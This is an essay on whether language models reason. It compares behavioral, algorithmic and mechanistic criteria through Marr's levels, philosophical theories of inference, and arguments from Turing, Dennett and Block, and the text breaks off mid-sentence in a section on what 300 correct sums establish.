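# What Counts as Reasoning in a Language Model: Criteria from Behavior, Algorithm and Internal Mechanism

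## What would it take to say that a language model reasons?

People in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and philosophy who argue about whether language models reason often agree on what the models can do, but disagree about what the word "reason" requires. Some ask only for right answers over a wide enough range of problems. Others say the model must reach its answers by a certain kind of procedure. Still others want evidence from inside the model that it worked the answer out in steps.

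A simple example shows how these views differ. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly completed it with "Austin", but it could have done so in several ways. It may have reproduced a stored ending from a nearly identical sentence in its training text. Or "Dallas" and "capital" may each have made "Austin" more likely, because it often appears near both words, without anything in the model representing Texas. Or the model may have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Nobody can tell which of these happened from the answer alone.

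Suppose the model gets such questions right for every large American city. Someone who asks only for right answers will say that it reasons about them. Someone who cares about the procedure will say so only if the model combined the two facts, and someone who wants internal evidence will hold off until an experimenter has looked. (Lindsey and colleagues did look, and report signs of a two-step route and a shortcut working side by side, which is awkward for anyone hoping for a plain yes or no.)

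### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers that a computer uses to turn one list of numbers into another. Training tunes the adjustable numbers on examples, and the basic task is to predict the next token in a text. A token can be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

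The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses arithmetic to revise the vectors, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the vector for "bat" may begin with traces of both the sport and the animal, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The vectors partway through the stack are called hidden states because they are neither the input nor the output. Anyone who has the model's files can print them out, but it is hard to know what they mean.

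A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from the input to a probability for every possible next token. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. So if a model immediately replies "Austin", any combining of facts must have happened within a single forward pass. Developers also train many current models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These tokens become input to later passes, so an intermediate result such as "Texas" can be stored in the text rather than only in the hidden states.

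A benchmark is a standard set of questions with known right answers that researchers use to score models. Models now score very well. Keller and Eisenmann mention gold-medal performance on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but say that what such performance reveals about the underlying cognition is still highly disputed. A benchmark score is a count of right answers, so, like the answer "Austin", it doesn't show how the model reached them.

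### Marr's cash register

Much of the vocabulary for talking about this gap comes from the study of vision. In his book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels. He explained the levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

A description at the computational level states what the device does and why. The register does addition, so it maps 3 and 4 to 7. Marr explains why it adds prices instead of multiplying them by looking at what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not change if the goods are rung up in a different order, or if they are sorted into two piles and each pile is paid for separately. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. Marr notes that these conditions define addition mathematically,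 so addition is the right thing for the register to compute.

The middle level, representation and algorithm, describes how the machine computes the function. The machine needs a notation for numbers and a procedure that works on that notation. The same function can involve different steps in different notations. To add 37 and 6 in decimal, the machine adds 7 and 6 to make 13, writes 3, carries 1 into the tens and gets 43. In binary, 37 is 100101 and 6 is 110. The columns stand for powers of two, the carry goes from the fours to the eights, and the result is 101011, which is also 43.

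The implementation level covers the physical parts. Gears, transistors, and a child with a pencil can all do column addition. Marr also mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden building set, that runs an unbeatable tic-tac-toe algorithm.

Marr thought the computational level mattered most, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He also thought the levels were only loosely coupled. In the dialogue that closes his book, he answers "Not really" when asked whether the levels are independent, but adds that the computational theory is rather independent of the other two.

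### Three criteria

The positions on the Dallas question can now have names.

- *Behavioral criterion*: a system reasons if its outputs are right over a suitable range of inputs, however it produces them.
- *Algorithmic criterion*: a system reasons only if it reaches its outputs by a procedure of a certain kind, such as applying rules step by step.
- *Mechanistic criterion*: one may say that a system reasons only once someone has shown that its internal states carry out the inference and cause the answer.

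Under the behavioral criterion, right answers are sufficient for saying that a language model reasons. Under the algorithmic criterion, a model reasons only if it uses the right kind of procedure. A stricter criterion also requires internal proof, so we can say that a model reasons only once its internals have been shown to carry out such a procedure.

The criteria correspond only partly to Marr's levels. The behavioral criterion and the computational level both concern the mapping from inputs to outputs, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess AI consciousness, equates its "behavioural level" with Marr's computational level. But Marr also wanted to know why the device computes that function. A complete record of the cash register's sums would not include the shoppers' conditions, which explain why it adds. This omission matters for a language model because its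 function could be to produce the likely next token, which training favors, or the true answer, which the user wants. These coincide in the Dallas example but may differ in other cases.

The algorithmic criterion fits the middle level better, although in a sense a language model's algorithm is already known. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, the software that turns input text into output text is a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. Someone who asks how the model got to "Austin" wants a coarser description of that arithmetic, in terms of cities and states. Whether the procedure counts as "applying rules" may depend on how coarse the description is.

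The mechanistic criterion fits Marr's algorithmic level better than his implementation level, because researchers who study a network's internals are usually trying to find out which algorithm it runs. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places both internal studies and carefully designed prompts at the algorithmic level, as two ways of studying the same representations and processes. The implementation level, taken strictly, would be the chips, and it would be odd to say that a model reasons on one make of chip but not on another that produces the same hidden states.

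### Criterion and evidence

A criterion for reasoning specifies what makes it true that a system reasons, whereas evidence gives grounds for believing that it does. The two can be of different kinds. For example, a model's behavior can be evidence for a claim about its internal mechanism.

A customer who cannot open the register can still learn something about its algorithm from a wrong total. Suppose the part that carries has broken. For 37 + 6, a decimal register with no carry prints 33, while a binary one prints 35. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits. He reported that he and Tomaso Poggio learned mainly from psychophysics, the experimental study of what people perceive, that the brain does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. He was warier of recordings from neurons, and advised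 "extreme caution" in drawing conclusions from them about algorithms. So evidence from behavior can bear on the algorithmic criterion, and evidence from inside does not automatically settle it. The customer's method depends on errors, though, and would reveal much less about a register that is never wrong.

Much of the disagreement over reasoning comes from confusing a definition of reasoning with evidence for it. Suppose two people both cite a model's olympiad medal. One thinks that solving such problems is what reasoning is. The other thinks that reasoning is a kind of procedure and that nothing else could plausibly have earned the medal. If a critic then shows that the model reached some of its answers by a shortcut, this weakens the second person's argument, but it matters to the first only if the shortcut also gives wrong answers somewhere in the relevant range of problems. *Levels of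 Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) describes a similar confusion over DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. Critics complained that DQN did not really know what a paddle or a ball was. That could mean that its goal was wrong, since it was trying to maximize the score and had no need to discover objects. It could also mean that its type of network was poorly suited to representing objects, which is a separate complaint and needs a separate reply.

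Inferring a procedure from behavior is unreliable for people too. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against assuming that people use something like inference rules because their behavior is consistent with logical reasoning. It argues that modern neural networks now show similar behavior, which undermines much of the evidence for symbols in human thought. Anyone who concludes from behavior that humans follow rules, but denies that a model with the same behavior does, needs a further reason.

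The mechanistic criterion, as worded, requires evidence, so a model that fails it could later pass because a laboratory published an experiment, even though the model had not changed. I think the criterion is best read as a rule about when to claim that a model reasons, with the algorithmic criterion defining what that claim means.

 

Read that way, it sets a standard that few current claims meet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the evidence about machine cognition into behavioral (what the model does), representational (what information its hidden states contain) and mechanistic (whether the model uses that information), and calls the division "similar but not identical" to Marr's. Most of the evidence in every area it surveys is behavioral. Internal evidence is strongest for models of small worlds such as game boards, and mostly absent for agentic systems, in which a language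 model acts through tools over many steps.

### The levels applied to language models

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply Marr's scheme to these systems. It places the training objective at the computational level. People understand this objective well because a model's makers define it explicitly. The objective supplies Marr's "why" and also yields predictions. A system trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is a likely string, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. Ku and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Counting to 29 is no harder than counting to 30, so a procedure that simply counts would be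 unlikely to produce that gap.

Ku and colleagues use patterns of error to infer how a model works at the algorithmic level. Models that take images as well as text sometimes report a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. People make the same mistake when they have to take in several objects at once, and Ku and colleagues read it as a sign that the models, too, process objects in parallel using features that the objects share. The implementation level covers the artificial neurons and the circuits they form. Here they distinguish finding information in a hidden state from showing that the model uses it. Showing use requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the state during a run. They also warn that a failed test may reflect the phrasing of the question more than a missing ability, so wrong answers need as much interpretation as right ones.

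Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, use the levels to classify 28 elements of reasoning from the cognitive science literature. The computational level contains four "invariants", properties that any valid reasoning must have, such as freedom from contradiction. The algorithmic level contains seven ways of organizing knowledge (by cause, by time, as a hierarchy) and twelve operations on it, including checking a step and backtracking from a bad one. The remaining five elements are controls, such as choosing a strategy or noticing the limits of one's knowledge, and belong to a level between these two. Li and colleagues do not cover the implementation level.

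They then looked for the elements in 192,000 written traces from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. Nearly every element appeared in the models' traces. The models differed from people in monitoring and control. When people went wrong, their transcripts became incoherent, whereas the models' failed traces still read as highly coherent. These findings show that models can write down reasoning steps, but they support the algorithmic criterion only to the extent that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

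Both frameworks assume that a finding can be assigned to one level. Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, objects that the scheme is a "leaky abstraction" for these models, meaning that its boundaries do not hold, and that anyone who draws a line between levels must justify it. The longer version of the paper places the discovery of circuits at the algorithmic level and reserves the implementation level for hardware details such as processors, memory and rounding errors. Ku and colleagues place the same circuits at the implementation level, but grant that neural networks blur the boundary between the two levels.

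Angelou's classification seems better for the question of reasoning, because a circuit that mapped "Dallas" to "Texas" and "Texas" to "Austin" would interest people as a procedure, whatever hardware ran it. But the choice of label doesn't change the experiment. Anyone who reports that a network "implements" a two-step inference still has to say whether they mean that the model's answers fit such an inference, that its hidden states contain the intermediate step, or that its answers depend on that step.

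## What have philosophers required of reasoning?

The algorithmic criterion requires "a procedure of a certain kind" without specifying the kind. Philosophers have tried to specify it, mostly for human reasoning. They ask what distinguishes reasoning from a sequence of mental states in which one merely causes the next. Many use "reasoning" and "inference" interchangeably.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so she concludes that the streets are wet. Her first two beliefs caused the third, but inference must involve more than one belief causing another.

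To show why, Boghossian borrows a case from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline and so believes that he sees her. The belief startles him into dropping his coffee, the coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that it is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

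Requiring a more direct cause than the one in the coffee example isn't enough, because one thought can directly cause another without any inference. Whenever a habitual depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. Nothing comes between the two thoughts, but he hasn't inferred the second from the first. This case is more troubling for language models than the coffee example. If "Dallas" and "capital" each simply made "Austin" more likely, the link would be just as direct, and it would look a lot like the depressive's habit.

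### Following a rule

In his 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, John Broome holds that reasoning is an operation a person carries out on the contents of her attitudes by following a rule. In the rain example, the rule is modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". Broome then has to explain what following a rule is without appealing to more reasoning.

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, explains following a rule as a disposition with two parts. The person tends to act in a certain way, and the act tends to seem right to her relative to the rule. Someone picking a number at random may say 125, and so may someone adding 68 and 57, but only the second answer seems right relative to the rules of addition. Seeming right means being open to correction, not having a feeling. Someone who picks a number at random has nothing to check, but someone who says that nine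 sixes are 54 can check by subtracting 6 from 60, and would drop her answer if the results differed.

The account allows for bad reasoning, since a person can misapply a good rule or correctly follow a bad one. So a mistake alone doesn't rule out reasoning.

Broome's condition mainly concerns the process, so it suits the algorithmic criterion. But it also includes a minimal attitude toward the act. This attitude needn't involve any thought about reasons. For example, a man who avoids the lines on the sidewalk is following a rule, and stepping on a line seems wrong to him even if he thinks the game is silly.

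### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's more demanding "taking condition" is that a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. He adapted it from the logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote of judging something because one is aware of other truths that justify it. Boghossian replaced "is aware" with the weaker "takes" to allow for bad reasoning and reasoning from false premises. The depressive fails the condition because he doesn't regard his own fun as evidence of suffering.

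The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible and not just unwise. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but hardly anyone could infer it from them in one step, because without the proof they couldn't see that the axioms support it. A person who announced the theorem straight after reading the axioms would be right, which is enough to meet the behavioral criterion, but Boghossian would deny that she had inferred it. He admits, however, that his condition doesn't solve the problem of deviant chains, since the taking must itself cause the conclusion "in the right way".

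Wright (2012) objects that inferring need not end in a belief. People also infer from suppositions, and from claims they think are false, to find out what would follow. Boghossian accepts this and says his account extends to such cases.

The taking condition concerns the subject's attitude to its own inference, and none of the three criteria captures that neatly. Two people could give the same answers while only one of them took her premises to support her conclusions, so behavior alone doesn't show whether the condition holds. An experimenter might find an internal state that seems to play this role, as the mechanistic criterion requires, but Boghossian means something the whole person does, not a part of her. The algorithmic criterion could be extended to count the taking as one more step in the procedure, but that raises a problem Lewis Carroll published in 1895.

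### Carroll's regress

Carroll's short dialogue has a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but keeps asking Achilles why she must accept the conclusion. In the rain example, she begins by accepting two premises:

1. It rained last night.
2. If it rained last night, the streets are wet.

Why, she asks, should she accept that the streets are wet? Achilles says that it follows from 1 and 2. She is happy to write that down as well:

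3. If 1 and 2 are true, the streets are wet.

She accepts 3 too. But now the argument has three premises, and she can ask why those three should make her accept the conclusion. Achilles has to add another:

4. If 1, 2 and 3 are true, the streets are wet.

The same question arises about 4, and then about 5. Each time Achilles adds the rule to the list as a premise, the tortoise needs another rule to get from the longer list to the conclusion, so the list grows forever and she never concludes anything about the streets.

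This threatens any view on which applying a rule requires a further belief about the rule. If taking the premises to support the conclusion means believing 3, and the thinker has to reason from 3, she can never finish an inference. Calling 3 a background belief instead of a premise doesn't solve the problem because, as Boghossian points out, the difference is presumably that the thinker bases her conclusion on the premises and not on the background belief, and basing is what needed explaining. He also worries that beliefs about premises and conclusions are too sophisticated for children, who can still reason. For example, a boy playing hide-and-seek can see his friend's bicycle against a tree and work out that the friend must be behind the hedge.

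By 2018, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian thought he could answer the regress. On his account, a thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion by intuition. It just strikes her that they do, so she needs no earlier inference. This state can guide her without serving as a premise, much as a tennis player's general intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right controls his strokes, though he doesn't reason from it during the rally. In quick, everyday inferences, where people don't notice being in such a state, Boghossian says it is tacit.

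The tennis example seems to stop the regress. But a tacit state that guides thought without the thinker consulting it is hard to tell apart from a disposition to follow the rule, which is what Broome had proposed. He agrees that some rule-following must be "blind", and he argues that being disposed to believe the conclusion, and to have this seem right, already amounts to implicitly taking the premises to support it. But he resists making the taking condition a requirement from the start. It doesn't fit the case where someone intends an end and comes to intend the means, because her reasoning there does not involve one proposition supporting another.

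The regress gives no special reason to deny that machines reason, because any reasoner, whatever it is made of, eventually has to apply a rule without first reading it. A program can store modus ponens as a line of data, but something then has to act on that line.

### Accounts without taking

Some philosophers therefore place the rule in the architecture of the mind. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) propose that the core of inference is a step between language-like mental representations, guided by such a rule. Their condition concerns only this process and does not require the thinker to have any belief about the rule. They argue that this step is already enough for an implicit kind of taking, so they give the taking condition a lesser role rather than rejecting it outright.

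Hilary Kornblith sets a weaker requirement, that representations interact on the basis of their content. By this standard, he counts the piping plover's behavior as reasoning. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing so for a particular animal that has proved harmless. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at a rolling pellet. Kornblith's requirement is also a condition on process, and Boghossian replies that it counts too much as reasoning, since the depressive's thoughts also respond to each other's content.

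Mark Richard places the condition after the inference. Suppose a man notices that the light won't go on, and it simply occurs to him that he probably pulled a wire loose while changing the bulb. On Richard's view, the man didn't perform the inference, but he is responsible for the conclusion because he can keep, reject or check it. Richard therefore also requires an attitude, but towards a result instead of a step.

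*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) denies that every account of inference must satisfy the taking condition. It proposes instead that an account should explain why it is odd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." This is similar to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The test still concerns the subject's attitude to its own inference, but it doesn't assume that the attitude is part of inferring.

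### Do these accounts admit language models?

Boghossian excludes machines from the kind of inference that matters for judging people's rationality. He argues that this kind of inference requires the reasoner to be responsible for reasoning well or badly, and people hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible instead. He acknowledges that he is stipulating which notion of inference interests him. The exclusion also covers animals and the human visual system, however well they perform. Neither a better benchmark score nor a discovery about a network's internal mechanism could overturn it.

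In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of these debates, Millière and Buckner (2026) reach a similar verdict about demanding accounts with a different argument. If reasoning is a way of revising beliefs, and language models have no beliefs, then they don't reason. Whether they have beliefs is controversial. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, argued in 2007 that a robot cannot reason because it cannot ask itself whether two propositions are consistent. A current model can write that question in its chain of thought and then answer it. Someone who thinks the model has no beliefs will say that it has only written the words and hasn't asked itself anything.

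Broome's account is easier to apply. One could test whether a model withdraws an answer that fails a check and keeps one that passes. A model that withdrew its answer whenever a user objected would fail this test, because it would be responding to the objection rather than to the rule. Passing the test would not settle whether the answer had "seemed right" to the model in Broome's sense, though he allows that this attitude may consist in a disposition.

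Models have the best chance of counting as reasoners under accounts based on process alone. Millière and Buckner explain that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require the rule to be logical and to work the same way whatever the premises are about. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to trace chains of variables in small programs. If a is b and b is 7, for example, it has to find that a is 7. The method it learned did not depend on the particular names or values. Millière and Buckner call this a clear case of content-independent computation but leave open whether it meets the full definition, which also requires language-like representations. The network was trained on such programs and not on ordinary text, so the result is better evidence of what this type of network can learn than of what any chatbot does.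 Millière and Buckner also mention a still looser standard, which Buckner has defended elsewhere, that would accept general procedures based on similarity and heuristics.

### A machine for predicting tokens

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds that standard definitions of reasoning amount to thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that language models do not meet them.

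Højer describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes any text x up to some maximum length and returns a probability for every possible next token. Running it repeatedly gives a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The current state here is all the text the model can read, so the next token can depend on any of that text. Training fits κ to the regularities of human writing but does not force it to respect logic. Højer says that when the output looks logical, it reflects regularities in the data.

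He offers two ways to measure how nearly a kernel respects logic. The first takes a change t that should make no logical difference, such as swapping the order of two premises, and compares the two sets of probabilities:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

The distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of next tokens. If a model gives "wet" a probability of 0.90 before the swap and 0.84 after it, ε is at least 0.06. The other measure takes a rule such as modus ponens and requires, for every conclusion y that the rule licenses from x,

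κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

A perfect reasoner would have ε and δ equal to zero. But the second measure, δ, is too strict as stated. If two conclusions follow from a text, a model cannot give each of them a probability above one half, so δ can't fall below one half however good the model's logic is. It should apply only to texts that call for one particular conclusion.

The larger problem is that a Markov kernel describes only inputs and outputs. A theorem-proving program that reads a text of limited length and applies modus ponens flawlessly is also a Markov kernel, one that gives the right token a probability of 1. Being a kernel therefore doesn't disqualify language models from reasoning. Højer's remaining objection is that their logic is approximate and comes with no guarantee. This objection is damaging if reasoning means applying rules exactly, but that requirement needs its own defense. Højer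 prefers the term "inference", which in statistics means generalizing from a sample. The change would not help philosophers, who usually place the same requirements on "inference" as on "reasoning".

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree that models lack understanding but conclude that they can reason anyway. Models with a chain of thought imitate a person thinking aloud. They write a step, build on it, and sometimes flag a mistake and try another approach. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that it can be "purely behavioral". They point out that children also learn to reason by copying others, and that adults often use methods whose principles they never understood. They don't claim that the imitation is robust, since one wrong step can spoil everything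 after it, and a model without common sense will make errors that a person would not.

Part of this argument is about process, despite the word "behavioral". Kempt and Lavie distinguish these models from mere parrots on the grounds that the models gain information from their own written steps. That part of the argument would fail if the steps made no difference to the answer. Their phrase "own intellectual capacity" would also presumably exclude Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds every reply in a giant table.

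Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, think that a language model only appears to reason. They focus on abduction, or reasoning from an effect to a likely cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. If asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then settle on the battery, as a mechanic might. But according to Floridi and colleagues, it has only strung together probable sentences about car trouble, which usually end by picking the likeliest cause. They say that the model can propose explanations but does not test them against the world, and that it will offer one even when none is justified. They also cite failures on reworded puzzles, though several of the studies they discuss tested older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4).

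Unlike a mechanic with the hood open, the model does no testing. But a mechanic on the telephone also has only the description to go on, and is surely still reasoning. As for chance, Floridi and colleagues themselves observe that whether a process looks random depends on how one describes it. In their example, Jones wears a suit exactly when his morning coin toss lands heads. His clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know about the coin, although he is following a strict rule. Similarly, a model can draw its tokens at random from probabilities that it computed in an orderly way.

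### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot reason because it was trained to predict tokens and therefore does nothing else. They find two mistakes in it. The argument leaves out later training, which fits a model to other goals, such as giving helpful and honest answers. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. The second mistake is more important because it applies even to a model with no later training. Similarly, hearts spread through natural selection because they helped animals reproduce, but a description of what hearts do is incomplete without the fact that they pump blood.

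This answers Floridi and colleagues' argument that models don't perform abduction because they maximize probability. It also answers Højer's fallback point that a model, however complex, is still optimizing for the most likely next token. A network could lower its prediction error on the Dallas sentence by storing the ending or by combining two facts, and the objective doesn't determine which.

Exposing the fallacy leaves other arguments against reasoning in language models intact. Højer is right that the training objective doesn't guarantee logical consistency, and pointing out the fallacy doesn't answer someone who thinks reasoning requires that guarantee. Millière and Buckner themselves accept that mathematical results about an untrained architecture can show that it can't solve some problems. Failures on altered puzzles are evidence about the trained model, so they don't depend on the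 training objective. Boghossian's exclusion of machines doesn't depend on it either, since it would apply equally to a machine built in some other way. Exposing the fallacy also gives no positive reason to think that a model reasons, because a network trained to predict tokens might still have learned only a large store of endings.

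## Are correct answers enough?

A network that had only memorized a large number of answers would still meet the behavioral criterion if they were correct across a wide enough range of questions. Many people see this as a reason to reject the criterion. Its defenders can reply that no set of memorized answers could cover a wide enough range. Philosophers were debating that reply long before language models existed.

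### Turing's game and Dennett's strategy

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Any question is allowed, and Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. According to Millière and Buckner, language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test.

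Turing treated success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet do it so differently from a person that it loses. He also thought that questioning could expose rote learning, as it does when an examiner checks whether a student has learned something "parrot fashion". In his example, a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks its author whether "a spring day" would do as well. The author replies that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. A machine that only played a recording of the sonnet could not answer such questions.

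Turing's game tests whether a machine can pass for a person, which can require wrong answers. In his sample exchange, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The behavioral criterion shares the game's open range of questions but doesn't require a machine to hide its accuracy.

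The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to treat behavior as more than a symptom of thought. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. He called this strategy the intentional stance, and later argued that any system whose behavior it reliably predicts in a great many cases really is a believer. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says that talk of beliefs and intentions captures patterns in human affairs that persist despite all sorts of physical disturbance. A Martian who charted every physical movement but had no notion of belief could not explain why an Earthling's predictions came true.

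Applied to reasoning, Dennett's idea is that a system reasons if assuming that it does lets us predict its behavior across open-ended circumstances. Suppose someone thinks that a model answers the Dallas question by finding the state and then its capital. She will predict "Austin" for Houston, "Sacramento" for Fresno, and "Oklahoma City" for Dallas if a story moves Dallas to Oklahoma. Someone who thinks the model has stored one sentence can't make any of these predictions. If the predictions keep coming true, a follower of Dennett will say that the model reasons.

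Millière and Buckner describe a particularly strong view of this type, from Cappelen and Dever (2025). People can reliably tell when someone has answered a question, and Cappelen and Dever apply the same practice to language models. They argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so anyone justified in saying that a model answered is also justified in ascribing beliefs and intentions to it, without first looking inside the network.

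### Block's machine

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no pattern of behavior is sufficient for intelligence, by which he meant something like having thought or reason. He first strengthened the view he was attacking, because human judges are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had found this with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

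So Block left out the judge and defined conversational intelligence as "the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of verbal stimuli. He chose the word "capacity" so that the definition would include someone who is paralyzed or pretending to be stupid.

He then described a machine that has this capacity. People could type only finitely many sequences of sentences in an hour, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out the sequences in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the sequences that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the sequences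 that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues until the hour is up.

The machine always has a sensible reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems could respond identically to everything anyone might say, even though only one of them is intelligent. The argument doesn't depend on the one-hour limit, since a longer list would cover a longer conversation, and people can't converse forever either.

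Block accepts that intelligent beings could work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He says that denying they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". His machine shows only that one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent. He says the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits that he can't say much more about what that richness is.

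### Replies to Block

Nobody could build this machine. Block starts from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. A claim about the nature of intelligence covers every possible case, so an imaginary counterexample can refute it.

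Block's table counts against the behavioral criterion as a definition, but much less against behavior as evidence. If a real system converses sensibly for an hour about whatever anyone brings up, we can be sure it isn't using the full table, because the table wouldn't fit in the universe. Block does suggest shrinking it by restricting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English, storing the replies as a branching tree, and settling for the performance of an ordinary, easily bored person.

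Someone might also object that the sensible conversation does show real thought, but that the thought is the programmers'. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. Block agrees that this machine only repeats its makers' thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is a brilliant player. But Block denies that this is true of every machine people build. If they gave a machine general methods of learning and problem solving, what it did with them would be its own work. In a footnote, he adds that his table machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by cosmic accident. Nobody would have done the thinking in that case, so the machine must be unintelligent because its processing is so simple.

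The people who wrote a language model's training text may likewise have done the thinking behind some of its answers. Millière and Buckner acknowledge that models memorize some training passages word for word. But they point out that models also produce text that appears nowhere in the training data, and can memorize only a limited amount, so the models are not literally machines of Block's kind.

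A third reply is to amend the criterion. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, held that intelligence has to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Responding to an early version of Block's paper, Dennett proposed that sensible replies should count only if the system producing them avoids such an explosion. This would exclude Block's list, which grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

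Block calls this a capitulation, because it puts a condition on the internal processing. He also finds the condition ambiguous. Some version of his machine may meet it if a system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, but human beings may not meet it if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether. A computer that calculated a person's replies from the paths of all the particles in her body might meet the condition, though Block doubts it would be intelligent.

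Block is right that the amended criterion is no longer purely behavioral, since how a system produces its answers now matters. But the concession is small if the added condition is just a limit on size, because anyone who knows how much a system can store can apply that limit without knowing what procedure the system follows.

### Counting the entries

A model that correctly adds every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 may have only memorized the sums. There are 1,000 such numbers, so a table for adding any two of them needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 entries, which is small enough for an ordinary phone to store.

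There are 10²⁰ numbers with up to 20 digits, so a table for adding any two of them would need 10⁴⁰ entries. Current networks have billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*). Even if a network with a trillion parameters stored a thousand sums in each, it would hold only 10¹⁵ sums, or one in every 10²⁵. It would almost certainly have no entry for a randomly chosen pair of numbers.

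A model that reliably gets random 20-digit sums right isn't using pure lookup, but its success doesn't show what method it uses. It might add column by column and carry, as children learn to do, which still involves a small lookup table of the 100 sums of two single digits. It might convert the numbers to binary first. Or it might use a faulty method whose faults the test happened to miss.

### What 300 right answers establish

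Suppose a model gets 300 out of 300 randomly chosen sums right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is

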